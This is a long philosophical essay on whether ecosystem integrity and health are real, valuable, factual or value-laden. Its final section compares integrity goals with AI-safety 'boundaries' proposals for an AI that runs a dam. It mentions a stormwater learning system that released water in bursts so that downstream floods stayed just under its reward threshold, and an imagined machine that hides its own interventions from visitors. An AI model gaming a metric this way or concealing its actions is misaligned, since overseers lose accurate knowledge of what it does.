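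Scoville replies by separating several beliefs that Sagoff treats together. Someone can believe that ecosystems follow laws without believing that they have goals, because a law can determine what happens next even if there is no state that ecosystems are meant to reach. Scoville agrees with Sagoff that ecologists have found no general laws that would let them predict an ecosystem's future, but he denies that everything in ecology is accident. For instance, food webs almost always narrow towards the top, because less energy is available at each step up the food chain.

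Scoville makes a similar distinction about how things are "supposed to be". Someone could believe that nature is chaotic and has no goal, and also that whatever natural processes produce is how things ought to be. Scoville is right that these beliefs are consistent, but they would be a poor foundation for integrity. If a landslide left silt on a gravel bed and the fish that spawned there were lost, both the silt and the loss would be as they ought to be, and only changes caused by humans could violate the standard.

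His main, simpler reply is that a concept of integrity should be consistent with science, so its defenders should give up any belief that ecosystems aim at balance, a final stage or anything else. Sagoff's objection then counts against those outdated beliefs, which the concept of integrity does not need.

None of Karr's twelve metrics depends on ecosystems having a design, though words such as "balanced" and "integrated" in his definition may suggest one. The word "appropriate" is more troublesome, because an assessor needs a reason to call certain species appropriate to a place. Scoville's reason is mainly that they have lived there for a long time and fit in with the species around them. That reason involves no purpose, but it also doesn't explain why anyone should keep those species.

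One of his answers to that question draws on Karr, who argued that the living systems that evolved at a site have already proved able to persist through its normal variations. People can therefore learn from areas with integrity what successful functioning looks like in that region, which is useful even for land they farm. This reason doesn't depend on ecosystems having been designed, but it does depend on the future resembling the past, so it weakens as the climate moves beyond the variation that the species there have survived.

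Sagoff wants people to keep caring about nature while recognizing that their commitments to it are ethical and cultural. He faults Fitzsimmons for merely debunking ideas that influence the public so strongly, and ecologists for presenting those ideas as science.

### The exchange of 2021 and 2022

Two decades later, the philosopher Yasha Rohwer and the environmental writer Emma Marris made a related case in *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* (*Conservation Science and Practice*, 2021). They argue that ecosystems are too dynamic to be the kind of thing that has integrity, since even relationships between species that evolved together are fleeting on a geological scale. They believe that people who speak of integrity usually mean diversity, complexity or their own cultural connections with ecosystems they love, and that appeals to integrity often leave out what people lose when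 an ecosystem changes. They conclude that conservationists should name the values they have in mind and stop using the concept of integrity.

In *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*, Karr, Larson and Chu (2022) answer that four decades of work have produced effective methods of biological monitoring, which show when and where human activity has altered living systems. Biologists have applied these methods most thoroughly in streams and rivers, but also in places as different as tropical forests and coral reefs, and on every continent except Antarctica. Karr and his co-authors add that biological integrity is already a fundamental goal in law, and that the idea helps scientists, managers, lawmakers and the public talk to one another.

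Marris and Rohwer (2022) replied in the same issue, in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful…*, that a useful concept can still be neither real nor morally valuable.

The two sides mean different things by "valuable". Karr and his co-authors defend integrity as a paradigm for conservation, and their evidence is about how people have used it. Rohwer and Marris ask whether integrity is worth protecting for its own sake, as the word "morally" in their 2022 reply makes clearer. Forty years of successful monitoring could not answer that question, because a measure can be useful even if what it measures is not good in itself.

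The two sides also mean different things by "real". Rohwer and Marris deny that an ecosystem is a whole. Monitoring shows that the life of a site can differ measurably from what biologists expect in the region, and that human activity often explains the difference. Both claims can be true, just as a surveyor can count the shops a town has lost whether or not the town was ever a whole.

Usefulness is still some evidence of reality. If an instrument keeps responding to events that its makers did not have in mind, it is probably detecting something. Karr's index did this at Copper Slough and Wertz Woods. But it detected a departure from regional expectations, which can happen whether or not the ecosystem is a unit. Marris and Rohwer are therefore right that usefulness doesn't prove integrity real in their sense. Their argument from geological time is not conclusive, though, because a thing can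 be both brief and cohesive. An adult mayfly lives for only a day or so, but it is still an organism. The case against ecosystem integrity depends more on how loosely the parts of ecosystems fit together than on how soon ecosystems change.

Rohwer and Marris say that the word "integrity" is "typically" a proxy for other values. They may well be right about many speeches and park brochures, but Karr's work is an exception. Angermeier and Karr judged that the Apalachicola estuary had lost integrity even though it had gained fish species, so they were not using the word to mean diversity. Cultural attachment doesn't fit Karr's practice either, since biologists score small headwaters among maize fields that hardly anyone visits.

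Their complaint about overlooked losses applies better to one part of Karr's thinking. He and Angermeier count only human-caused changes as losses of integrity, so a stream that loses fish to a landslide keeps its integrity, even though anyone who valued those fish has lost them.

The sides also disagree about whether to stop using the word "integrity". Rohwer and Marris want conservationists to say what they mean, but under a law that protected "diversity" instead of "integrity", the change in the Apalachicola would count as an improvement. Rohwer and Marris could answer that people valued the estuary as a nursery for young fish and that the law should specify this. Lawmakers would then need a list of what people value in each estuary, and many estuaries have no such list.

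## Are judgements of integrity and health facts or values?

If a biologist finds six of the twelve fish species expected in a stream, the ratio of 0.5 is a fact about the catch and the model behind the expectation. If the report also calls the stream "poor" or "unhealthy", critics suspect that it expresses someone's preferences. They are often right, but they tend to run together three different charges:

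- The terms are value-laden. People who call a stream healthy approve of its condition, or at least chose to measure it because they care about it.
- The standards are conventional. People settled on them by agreement or habit and could have settled on others.
- The standards are arbitrary. Nobody has a good reason to prefer them to the alternatives.

Arbitrary standards would make an assessment nearly worthless. But a standard can be both value-laden and conventional without being arbitrary.

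### A bridge and a blood pressure reading

The weight limit on a bridge depends on both facts and values. Suppose engineers calculate that a bridge would collapse under 60 tonnes. They post a limit because they want people to get across alive, which is a value. If their code requires a safety factor of 3, the limit is 20 tonnes, and with a factor of 2 it would be 30. Two countries could reasonably choose different factors, so the limit is partly a convention. But nobody could defend a limit of 80 tonnes, and once the limit is set, a weighbridge can show whether a lorry exceeds it.

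Judgements of human health also depend partly on convention. The philosopher Jamieson (1995), in *Ecosystem Health: Some Preventive Medicine*, points out that German doctors treat low blood pressure that American doctors would take as a sign of health, and that even normal body temperature differs between societies. These examples are part of his case for doubting that "ecosystem health" is useful as a technical term. If human health is less objective than it looks, calling a forest healthy won't make an environmental goal objective either. Yet he also says that some people are plainly ill on any reasonable account. He thinks that some values are better than others, and that values can be more than private tastes without being part of the fabric of the world, because people can give one another reasons for valuing a forest.

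In Jamieson's view, a value becomes objective through its role in a community's shared way of life. Callicott objected that this would have made slavery objectively good in ancient Greece. Jamieson answered that people can be right to oppose a value even when their society treats it as objective. This answer clears him of defending slavery, but it also implies that a community's agreement on a standard does not justify the standard without further reasons.

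Ecological indices contain choices of all these kinds. In Karr's index, the values of 1, 3 and 5 points are arbitrary but harmless, whereas the equal weighting of the twelve metrics can affect how streams rank. Reasons can narrow the choice of baseline but seldom settle it. The charge of arbitrariness therefore has to be assessed separately for each choice.

### Lackey's complaint

Lackey, who worked as an ecologist at the EPA, accepts that environmental policy has to rest on values, but he objects when scientists supply those values themselves and present the result as science.

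Lackey argues that nobody can call an ecosystem healthy without a preferred condition to compare it with. Scientists can describe that condition and predict which policies would bring it about, but they can't show that it is good. An official who declares a forest unhealthy has therefore already made a choice that belongs to the public. The word "healthy" also makes that choice hard to oppose, because opponents seem to be arguing for sickness. Lackey would prefer officials to drop the word and say exactly what they propose to do with the forest.

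He doesn't think consulting the public is simple. If a national forest's neighbours decide its future because they are the most affected, they will run it largely for their own benefit, but if all citizens have an equal say, city voters several time zones away may outvote the neighbours.

Doctors also compare patients with a preferred condition, and hardly anyone accuses them of disguising policy as science. One reason is that patients usually want to get well. Jamieson notes that a friend's illness can be a state she dislikes, whatever others think of it, whereas an ecosystem has no preference about its condition. The preferences at stake are those of the people discussing it, and when they disagree, they can't consult the ecosystem as a doctor can consult a patient.

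Lackey's best-known example is a wetland that a farmer might drain to grow corn. He says that either the wetland or the cornfield could count as healthy, depending on what society prefers. Advocates of ecosystem health give preference a smaller role. On Karr's account, for example, a field that loses its soil is unhealthy no matter how many people want corn. But the wetland and a well-run cornfield might both pass Karr's tests, and the choice between them would then be a matter of preference, as Lackey says.

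The example works less well against biotic integrity. The cornfield has almost no biotic integrity, however much the farmer and the voters like it, because its living community barely resembles that of the region's natural habitat. This comparison doesn't determine whether low integrity is bad.

### Does a benchmark commit anyone to a goal?

Karr (2009), in "Natural: A Benchmark, Not a Bias", answers this kind of complaint without naming a critic. Karr says that integrity is a benchmark, much as normal body temperature is for a person's health, and doesn't prescribe a goal for every place on Earth. Goals come from laws such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, and scientists provide evidence about which policies would comply with them.

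Measuring the distance from a benchmark doesn't commit anyone to reducing it. Surveyors measure a hill's height above sea level without implying that it should be lower. A timber company could use a fish index to find streams that have already lost their native species, and log beside those first.

Body temperature is a less helpful comparison, because almost everyone with a fever wants to be rid of it. Karr's class names create a similar expectation. Readers will assume that somebody ought to repair a stream rated "very poor", but they have to ask what follows from a score of 20 out of 60.

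Karr's own conclusions also require a value judgement in addition to a benchmark. He says that the evidence supports maintaining or restoring native species, and cites estimates that non-native species threaten about 40 percent of the species on the US list of threatened and endangered species and do about $120 billion of economic damage a year. These figures are a reason to act only for someone who wants to avoid the losses. Most people do, and the law protects the listed species, so this premise is easy to supply, but it doesn't come from counting fish. A landowner who prefers carp, and is legally allowed to keep them in a private pond, hasn't made a scientific mistake.

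Karr is more persuasive about the danger of dismissing ecologists as biased. In the 1950s a district forester moved to permit logging in the Bull Run watershed, which supplies water to Portland, Oregon. Timber sales were expected to bring in $1 million a year. Scientists and citizens warned that logging and road building would destabilize the soil. In the 1990s heavy rain washed soil and debris from logged areas and roads into the reservoirs, and the city had to shut down the supply temporarily. The warning was a prediction, and people who wanted both timber and clean water had as much reason to heed it as people who loved the forest.

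### Thick concepts

Karr's defence depends on people being able to describe a place without approving or disapproving of it. Some words make this difficult because they describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words "thick", and courage and brutality are examples. A "thin" concept, such as good, evaluates but describes hardly anything.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that a word like "brutal" could be split into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits that description. Charles Taylor replied that someone who didn't understand the word's evaluative point wouldn't know how to apply it to new cases. A person who had learned only that brutal acts cause pain might include dentistry and overlook cruelty that causes no visible injury.

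Nelson (1995), in *Health and Disease as 'Thick' Concepts in Ecosystemic Contexts*, argues that illness is a thick concept too. He imagines that one colleague, Paula, has an ulcer and another, Jack, giggles at the news. Jack either has a bad character or hasn't understood what "ill" means. Nelson infers that calling someone ill already gives others a reason for concern, so indifference needs an excuse.

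He supports this by criticising accounts that keep only one half of the concept. If health were merely functioning as evolution designed, leprosy would not be an illness in a species designed to get it and die at fifty. If illness were merely whatever society dislikes, enslaved people who ran away would have been sick, as defenders of slavery claimed when they diagnosed them with "drapetomania", a supposed disease of wanting to escape. Hypnotists could also cure cancer by persuading patients not to care about their tumours.

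Nelson thinks ecosystem health could work the same way, but only if an ecosystem has a value that doesn't reduce to what people want from it. A mechanic who talks about a "sick carburettor" is evaluating it, yet nobody thinks the carburettor has a moral claim to repair. If Chesapeake Bay had no such value, its sickness wouldn't matter morally as Paula's does. Nelson also fears that people could then define the Bay's health to suit themselves. Algae store carbon, so a society that cared only about stopping global warming might count an overgrowth of algae as a sign of health.

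Nelson bases his support for such a value on how people experience nature. In a story by the philosopher David Wiggins, a man walks out of his hotel one morning and is overwhelmed by the beauty of a range of blue mountains. Nelson argues that the man couldn't go on caring in the same way if he came to believe that he had merely projected the beauty onto them. He admits that this doesn't prove that ecosystems have value of their own. The psychological claim is also uncertain, since parents who believe that evolution explains their love for their children go on loving them.

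### Norton's ambulance and Callicott's division

Norton (1995), in *Objectivity, Intrinsicality and Sustainability*, agrees that ecosystem health is a thick concept, but sees no need for ecosystems to have a good of their own. He imagines Nelson's carburettor in a Red Cross ambulance full of wounded children. Repairing it would then be an urgent moral duty, although the carburettor would have no more value of its own than before. In the same way, people might have a duty to restore Chesapeake Bay because they owe it to future generations, or to the watermen who make their living there.

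Norton thinks Nelson has confused where a value is located with whether people can justify asserting it. His own test is that an environmental goal is objective when people can no longer resist it, because carrying on as they are would unjustifiably harm some present or future human being under every plausible set of scientific models. The test doesn't require value to exist outside human minds, but it relies on a judgement about which harms are unjustifiable.

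The ambulance example shows that the state of a thing can matter morally even if the thing has no good of its own. But if a second ambulance takes the children to hospital, the state of the first one's carburettor no longer matters morally. Likewise, if acid rain kills the fish in a remote lake that nobody uses, Norton can call the loss bad only if he can identify some present or future person whom it harms. If there is no such person, Nelson could still call the loss bad in itself, provided that he could establish his condition.

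Callicott's position lies between theirs. He once held, as Nelson does, that health is both a fact and a value, but he later separated the two. He now treats an ecosystem's health as an objective condition, the normal occurrence of its processes, but holds that people give that condition its value. They can value it for the ecosystem's own sake and not just for its usefulness, so he accepts talk of intrinsic value. In *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics*, Callicott (2002) rejects the pragmatists' assumption that arguments about intrinsic value have kept environmental ethics from influencing policy.

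Taylor's point about new cases suggests that Callicott's division suits integrity better than health. Someone who cared nothing for streams could learn to calculate O/E, or to apply the 1986 criteria for fish, and then score an unfamiliar stream as well as an enthusiast could. The score is therefore hardly thick, even if words in Karr's definition such as "balanced" are. Rapport's definition of health, however, includes meeting reasonable human goals, so nobody could apply it to an unfamiliar forest without some sense of which goals are reasonable.

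### Why value integrity?

If a low score isn't in itself a reason to act, people who defend integrity have to explain why they value it. Scoville gives several reasons.

Karr argues that places with integrity are a record of what can persist in a region. Scoville adds that people should therefore preserve many types of ecosystem, because ecologists can learn little about a bog from studying a desert spring.

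Another reason to protect these places is that they support the land people use. They can supply species to replenish farmed and logged areas, give threatened animals a migration route, store carbon and weaken storms. The Bull Run watershed filtered Portland's water for decades at no cost. Scoville accepts this argument but doesn't want to depend on it, because it would no longer justify protecting the watershed if desalination plants could supply the same water. He considers it a dangerous fantasy to expect technology to replace everything nature provides, and points out that poor communities might not get the substitutes. Still, he concedes that integrity may not always benefit people.

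He therefore also values integrity for its own sake. Landscapes with integrity are intricate and varied in ways that reward attention. People didn't make them, and they don't exist to serve a purpose. They also allow many kinds of plants and animals to flourish in their own way, including animals, such as wolves and crows, that can care about what happens to them.

These are real values, but they don't always count in favour of integrity. A feral pig can suffer as much as a native deer, and managers who want to restore native plants may have to kill the pigs. An abandoned quarry full of imported weeds also develops on its own, without a human purpose, and Scoville more or less admits this when he says that nature does so even in degraded places. Rohwer and Marris, who suspect that "integrity" stands in for other values, could find some support in his list.

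Sagoff, who later attacked the concept of integrity, defended a version of it in the 1980s. He doubted that appeals to usefulness could justify protecting nature in detail, but thought that society could adopt the health and integrity of ecosystems as an ethical and cultural goal. Ecologists could then legitimately describe these qualities and help to preserve them. He understood both as privative, meaning that they consist in the absence of something, in this case injuries that people cause. Lackey could accept this division of labour if the public really had chosen the goal.

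Scoville also proposes how much integrity people should aim for, which no index could determine. His long-term target is integrity across about half the Earth's surface, based partly on how much habitat large predators need. In 2015 protected areas covered about 15 percent of the land and 2.8 percent of the oceans. He would let serious reasons override this target, but he would sacrifice the ecological health of the land that people live on and use only in emergencies, if at all.

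### The sceptical case

Ecologists often assert that ecosystems have intrinsic value without arguing for it. In a recent preprint, *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman objects to one such assertion in the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists set out their profession's responsibilities. Newman, a biologist, shares the intuition that ecosystems matter in their own right, but thinks it can't support the duties people base on it.

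Newman distinguishes two senses of the claim that an ecosystem has value for its own sake. In the weak sense, people value the ecosystem for its own sake, as they might value a painting. Someone who burns the painting may wrong the people who love it, but doesn't wrong the painting. In the strong sense, the ecosystem has value whether or not anybody values it, and people can wrong the ecosystem itself. Newman accepts the weak claim. He argues that conservationists need the strong one if they want duties that bind everybody, but that it faces a difficulty however they defend it.

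Newman rejects the argument that an ecosystem has value for the same reason a person or a dog does, namely that things can go well or badly for it. In Newman's view, ecosystems have only functional goods. Calling a marsh healthy describes how it operates, just as saying that an engine runs smoothly does, and the engine is no better off for running smoothly.

Or they might say that integrity is a separate kind of value, independent of welfare. Newman then asks what should happen when it conflicts with other values. In his example, managers turn a rainforest into a strict reserve and forbid hunting and clearing by an indigenous community that has lived there for generations. If the forest's integrity and the community's welfare are both intrinsically valuable, that doesn't settle which should take priority.

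*The Nature of Value*, a philosophy dissertation, opposes the argument about welfare. It defends a "rational care" account of wellbeing, on which, roughly, what is good for a thing is what someone who cared about it would have reason to want for its sake. It concludes that ecosystems can have wellbeing and that their wellbeing consists entirely in health. But some collectors seem to care about vintage cars for the cars' own sake, and few people would say that a car has wellbeing, so the account needs a way to exclude cars without excluding ecosystems.

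The argument about conflict is weaker if it is meant to show that integrity has no value of its own. Liberty and safety also conflict, and nobody has a formula for weighing them, but both still matter. Newman grants that several independent values may exist and insists only that people who appeal to them explain how to choose between them. Scoville's rules about health and integrity are a start, but they don't specify which reasons are serious enough to override integrity.

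Conservation may not need the strong claim about intrinsic value. Many countries forbid owners to demolish historic buildings, even if the owners think them ugly, and no one has to prove that a building can be wronged. A legislature can likewise protect a river because enough citizens value it. This is the weak sense of intrinsic value, and it fits Callicott's view that people confer the value.

### What two opponents could agree on

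Suppose a dairy farmer wants to drain the land beside a stream and an angler wants it left alone. They hire a biologist, who finds nine native species in the stream. The best streams nearby suggest it should have 12, and old records suggest 18. The stream has 75 percent of the species expected on the modern baseline and 50 percent of those expected on the historical one. The farmer may prefer the modern figure and the angler the historical one, but both figures are arithmetically correct.

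| Part of the assessment | Could they agree? |
|---|---|
| Which fish the biologist caught, and how many | Yes, since either can have another expert check the catch |
| The share of expected species, with the baseline stated | Yes, if they accept the evidence for the list |
| Whether the stream has changed since the last survey | Yes, if the season and the netting effort match |
| What drainage would do to the fish | In principle, though the evidence may be thin |
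| A total score | Only that it follows from the scoring rules |
| Whether the result deserves the name "poor" | Probably not, because they tolerate different losses |
| Whether to drain the land | Not on this evidence alone |

The total score is part fact and part value because its weights involve a judgement about importance. Two people with different priorities could both confirm that Wertz Woods and Station 220 score 44 under Karr's rules, but an angler who cares most about sensitive species would still rank Station 220 higher.

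Assessments of health also involve both facts and values. Rapport would look for signs of distress, measure resilience, and evaluate the risks from human activity and natural forces. Once they had defined recovery, the farmer and the angler could agree on how long the stream took to recover from a drought. They could also agree on the chance that drainage would bury the gravel in silt, but they would probably disagree about whether the extra milk was worth that risk.

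Values can also affect decisions that look technical. When data are missing, a biologist has to choose whether to risk a false alarm or risk missing real damage. Karr's rule of giving full marks for missing data on hybrids and disease lowers the risk of a false alarm. The farmer would welcome that rule because a false alarm could stop the drainage, while the angler would rather risk a false alarm than miss real damage. They can agree on the evidence and still disagree about the rule. For Site X, where those data were missing, a biologist could report a total of 24 to 32 and state the rule that produces each figure.

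## How does preserving integrity differ from respecting a boundary as an instruction to an AI?

An AI that runs a dam needs instructions on how to treat the river below. It could be told to preserve the river's integrity, in Karr's sense, or to respect the river's boundaries. The second instruction comes from AI safety research, where several people have proposed that AI systems should respect the boundaries of people and other living systems. A boundary here is the interface between a system and its surroundings, which others should not cross without consent. An AI can usually respect a boundary by leaving the system alone, whereas preserving integrity may require it to work on the river indefinitely.

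### What counts as a boundary?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in a series of posts. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) describes a boundary as a membrane in the general sense of a layer that separates a living system from its environment. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border.

Critch's first argument for boundaries concerns bargaining. Negotiators compare each offer with what they will have if the talks fail. That fallback is secure only if the other side can't take it away, and for many people it is their home. If everyone leaves other people's homes alone, anyone can refuse a bad deal.

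His formal definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each moment into four parts:

- E, the environment;
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls and through which the system perceives;
- A, the active boundary, which the system mainly controls and through which it acts;
- V, the "viscera", or interior.

With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through P, and the interior affects the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. At each step, the inward leak is

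infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next interior state and action, when its present interior, actions and perceptions are already known. A persuasive argument adds nothing to infiltration because it enters through the ears, which are part of the system's perceptions (P), whereas an electrode in the brain adds to it by bypassing the senses. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak of information outwards.

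Critch also requires that the system make decisions that keep it going as a system of this kind. This lets him allow for consent. In his example, two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but each cell opens its membrane by following its own decision rule, so neither violates the other's boundary.

David Dalrymple (davidad) wants to use boundaries as a minimal morality for the first very powerful AI systems. According to *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he hopes that a small set of formal conditions, most of them prohibitions, would make human survival likely without requiring an AI to first learn everything people value. Boundaries suit this purpose if outsiders can agree on where they are. Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that outsiders often can, by measuring flows of information, whereas they can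 only infer someone's preferences from behaviour.

In the exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agrees that he mainly means the boundaries of human beings, and to some degree those of plants and animals. He also agrees that clean water and clean air would probably need separate rules because no boundary obviously contains them, which is a large exception if the goal is to protect a river.

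### Why does an ecosystem fit badly?

Water, seeds and animals cross any line that people draw around an ecosystem, and as Lackey pointed out, where they draw it depends on the problem they have in mind. Critch's formula doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose each time step is a year. Even for someone who knows everything about a river reserve and its edges one January, the depth of snow in distant mountains at that time helps predict how many fish the reserve will hold the next January. By the formula, infiltration is therefore high and the reserve hardly has a boundary.

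Very short time steps create the opposite problem. We can draw two thick shells around the reserve, one inside the other, and count the outer one as P and the inner one as A. If nothing can cross a shell in a single step, the environment reaches the interior only through P, and both leaks are zero. But the same construction works for a car park. Critch's other conditions might rule out the car park, but they don't determine where the shells around the reserve should go.

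People can still choose a line, such as the reserve's legal limits. One commenter on the exchange with Dalrymple notes that some boundaries, including those of property and municipalities, depend on law and custom. A legal line is enough to define trespass, but it doesn't help an AI decide which crossings to allow, because a spring flood and a discharge of sewage can enter by the same channel. A river can't accept one and refuse the other, as a person can with visitors. Wardens could decide for it, but they would need a baseline, meaning some idea of what normally enters a healthy river.

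Critch's bargaining argument doesn't carry over either, since a river has no negotiations to walk away from.

Preserving integrity looks like a good substitute for respecting a boundary because it doesn't require a membrane between the system and its surroundings. A biologist has to choose a site, but can compare the fish there with those expected in the region, no matter how many swim in and out.

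### One reserve, three problems

Suppose an AI runs a dam upstream of a river reserve and controls machines that can work inside the reserve. Under a boundary rule, the AI may not enter the reserve or change what crosses its legal boundary without the wardens' permission. Under an integrity goal, the AI must keep the reserve's living community comparable to that of natural habitat in the region. The comparison below is an inference from the definitions, not a proposal by Critch, Dalrymple or Karr.

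| Case | Instruction | The AI may not | The AI must | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dam alters the flow | Boundary | Change the agreed flow without permission | Keep to the agreed schedule | Anyone with a gauge at the edge of the reserve |
| | Integrity | Run the dam in a way that harms the native community | Release water when native species need it | Ecologists, after several years of surveys |
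| Imported carp already live inside | Boundary | Bring in more carp, or enter to kill them without permission | Do nothing further | Wardens, from a record of entries |
| | Integrity | Leave the carp to displace native species | Remove them, and keep removing them | Ecologists, by netting fish |
| The climate slowly warms | Boundary | Emit more greenhouse gas than some set limit | Do nothing further | Auditors, from the AI's energy use |
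| | Integrity | Let the community drift away from the standard | Cool the water or move species, for as long as the warming lasts | Ecologists, once someone has settled the standard |

The boundary rule is easiest to check in the case of the dam, but it can protect the wrong thing. Suppose the river naturally carries 60 cubic metres of water a second for one month in spring and 12 for the rest of the year. The dam evens this out to a steady 16. The same volume enters the reserve each year, but the fish that spawn during the spring flood no longer have a flood to spawn in. If the AI inherited the steady flow as its schedule, the boundary rule forbids the AI to bring back the flood without permission.

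A rule that banned only intrusions would be even worse, because the AI could shut off the river completely without anything crossing the boundary. Skin is limited as a protection in the same way, since someone can starve a prisoner without touching him.

Either instruction also has to specify which features of the flow matter. *Cultivated Wildness* (Zhang and Cantrell, 2023) describes a learning system that University of Virginia researchers trained on a simulated stormwater network, based on one in Norfolk, Virginia. The system controlled the outlet valves of two ponds. It received data on water depths and flooding, plus 24-hour forecasts of rain and tides, and the researchers rewarded it for preventing floods and keeping the ponds near a target depth. After rain, it repeatedly opened and closed the valves to release a little water at a time. This caused minor floods downstream but kept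 their total volume below a threshold. Zhang and Cantrell find the strategy promising and suggest that designers could train such a system to create small floods on purpose for the sake of new ecosystems. In a reserve where birds nest on gravel bars, a dozen small floods might do more harm than one large one.

Dalrymple's supporters have already discussed a problem like the one the carp pose. An explanation of his plan, quoted in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, concludes that boundaries could help protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the boundary. The carp were like an infection when they first swam into the reserve, but now that they breed there, they are more like a tumour.

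Dalrymple uses the example of a patient consenting to surgery to show why an AI that protects boundaries has to understand consent. The wardens could likewise invite the AI in to remove the carp. But if the rule also protects individual animals to some degree, each carp has its own boundary and has not consented. The integrity goal avoids this conflict only by giving the individual carp no weight. That goal may also commit the AI to permanent work if carp keep arriving from downstream, much as the crews at Lanphere Dunes have to weed every year. Under Angermeier and Karr's rule, the AI would also have to find out whether people had brought the carp.

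Warming is the hardest case for both instructions. Almost everyone contributes to it, but hardly anyone's share measurably affects a particular river. The commenter on Dalrymple's exchange asks whether even the carbon dioxide a person exhales could violate someone's boundary. A limit on emissions would settle what the AI may do, but someone has to choose the limit, and the river would keep warming even if the AI emitted nothing.

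The integrity goal requires a response, but the response depends on the baseline. Suppose the reserve's trout can survive summer temperatures of up to 20 degrees, and the summer peak is now 18.5 degrees and rises by 0.3 degrees a decade. If the standard includes the trout, the AI can leave the temperature alone for 50 years. After that, it has to cool the river by an extra 0.3 degrees each decade, perhaps by releasing cold water from the bottom of the reservoir, until there isn't enough cold water left. If the standard instead moves with the region's least disturbed streams, which may also be losing their trout, the AI might never have to cool the river. A survey of the trout can't settle whether they should remain part of the standard.

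### Restraint and maintenance

An AI that never touched the dam or entered the reserve would obey the boundary rule in all three cases, apart from its own emissions. It would fail the integrity goal as soon as the carp displaced native fish. The boundary rule mainly restrains the AI, while the integrity goal can require it to keep intervening, and it needs a standard of good condition to guide those interventions.

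Zhang and Cantrell describe the Florida Everglades as highly maintained, although city dwellers see a wilderness of about 6,000 square kilometres. The regional water authority uses pumps, gates, weirs and spillways to control the flow through thousands of miles of canals and pipes, and feeds continuous measurements into computer models.

An AI that must maintain an ecosystem's integrity needs more power than one that only has to stay out. It needs sensors, access to the site and control over water that other people may want. Its duties can also conflict. If two reserves depend on the same reservoir, there may not be enough water in a dry year to flood both in spring, although the AI could easily stay out of both. Wardens can waive a boundary rule, but draining a marsh reduces its integrity even if they allow it.

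Respecting boundaries can also require an AI to act rather than just stay out of the way. Dalrymple has proposed a "night-watchman" AI that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing else. He scores each citizen on how badly others have violated their boundaries and how far they fall short of a baseline of natural resources. The best possible score is zero, and the overall score is that of the worst-off citizen. If nine people score 0 and a tenth scores −5, the overall score is −5. To raise it, the AI must find out who is harming the tenth person and stop them, and Dalrymple thinks it would need to be able to make credible threats of force.

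*boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* supports Dalrymple's general approach but disagrees with telling an AI to minimize violations. The idea of a night watchman was still under discussion in July 2025, when Chris Lakin linked to the exchange with Dalrymple in a comment on Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

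Integrity, for its part, can become a duty of restraint if the instruction is simply not to lower it. What an instruction protects is therefore separate from how much it requires:

| | The AI restrains itself | The AI maintains the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Boundary** | Don't cross it without consent | Stop anyone from violating it |
| **Integrity** | Don't lower it | Keep it high, whatever is lowering it |

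An AI told not to lower the reserve's integrity could ignore the carp and any warming not caused by its own emissions. It would still have to avoid flattening the spring flood, even though doing so involves no intrusion. This is an advantage over a ban on crossing the boundary. But the AI would need a measure of integrity to know whether an action lowered it, and a way to estimate what would have happened without the action. If a release of cold water helped the trout and harmed the native mayflies, the AI would have to decide whether integrity had fallen overall.

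Measuring whether a boundary has been respected requires some of the same judgements as measuring integrity, including where the boundary lies and how to combine leaks over time. Critch allows taking the average or the worst moment, among other methods. Suppose one system has 2 bits of infiltration at each of four steps, while another has 8 bits at the first step and none at the next three. Both average 2 bits per step, but the worst moment is 2 bits for the first system and 8 for the second. An average can hide a brief but serious violation, much as a total score can hide the loss of a sensitive fish species.

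Critch, too, allows an AI to do more than hold back. In Part 3b he suggests that an AI has done "enough" when it has done what it takes to sustain a living or life-supporting system, and "too much" when it violates the boundaries of one. A river could well count as life-supporting, so his scheme leaves open the possibility of an AI maintaining one.

He also suggests combining a goal with limits, which he calls scoped consequentialism. An electrician's goal is to repair the wiring, and his scope covers what he may use and even what he should think about. He may not sneak into the house to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. In the reserve, the AI's goal could be to keep the fish that spawn in spring, and its scope could be the timing of releases from one dam, within limits the wardens had agreed. If the carp were the real cause of the decline, the AI would report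 this and wait. Some native fish might be lost in the meantime, but the wardens could check every action against those limits.

### A machine that keeps a place wild

In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis imagined an AI with far fewer limits. They asked whether a deep-learning system could sustain the autonomy of nonhuman ecological processes without direct human intervention. They started from the fact that keeping places wild increasingly takes intensive human work. Existing projects already use partly automated machines to sow seed and eradicate invasive species.

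The "wildness creator" imagined by Cantrell and colleagues would sense and alter the environment through physical equipment, promoting nonhuman influences and countering every human one. It would learn its own strategies instead of following human-programmed rules. *Automatic Wildness Creators?* (2020), a critical blog post on Zona-M by the technology writer Marco Fioretti, lists among the proposed tasks cancelling out human noise, blocking artificial light, and removing pollution and litter. The system would also hide its own work, so that visitors would see a place apparently free of human influence. Cantrell and colleagues offered this as a thought experiment and, according to Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell then taught, did not advocate it as the solution.

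The wildness creator would in effect build and maintain a membrane around a wild place, but only against people. Its instruction therefore combines a boundary rule with a maintenance goal, and the three cases show how unclear it is. The system would have to undo the dam's effect on the flow. It might remove the carp because people introduced them, or protect them because they are nonhuman and now survive without human help. Since people are warming the climate, countering all human influence would also mean cooling the whole valley, and making the place look untouched would then require an enormous amount of machinery.

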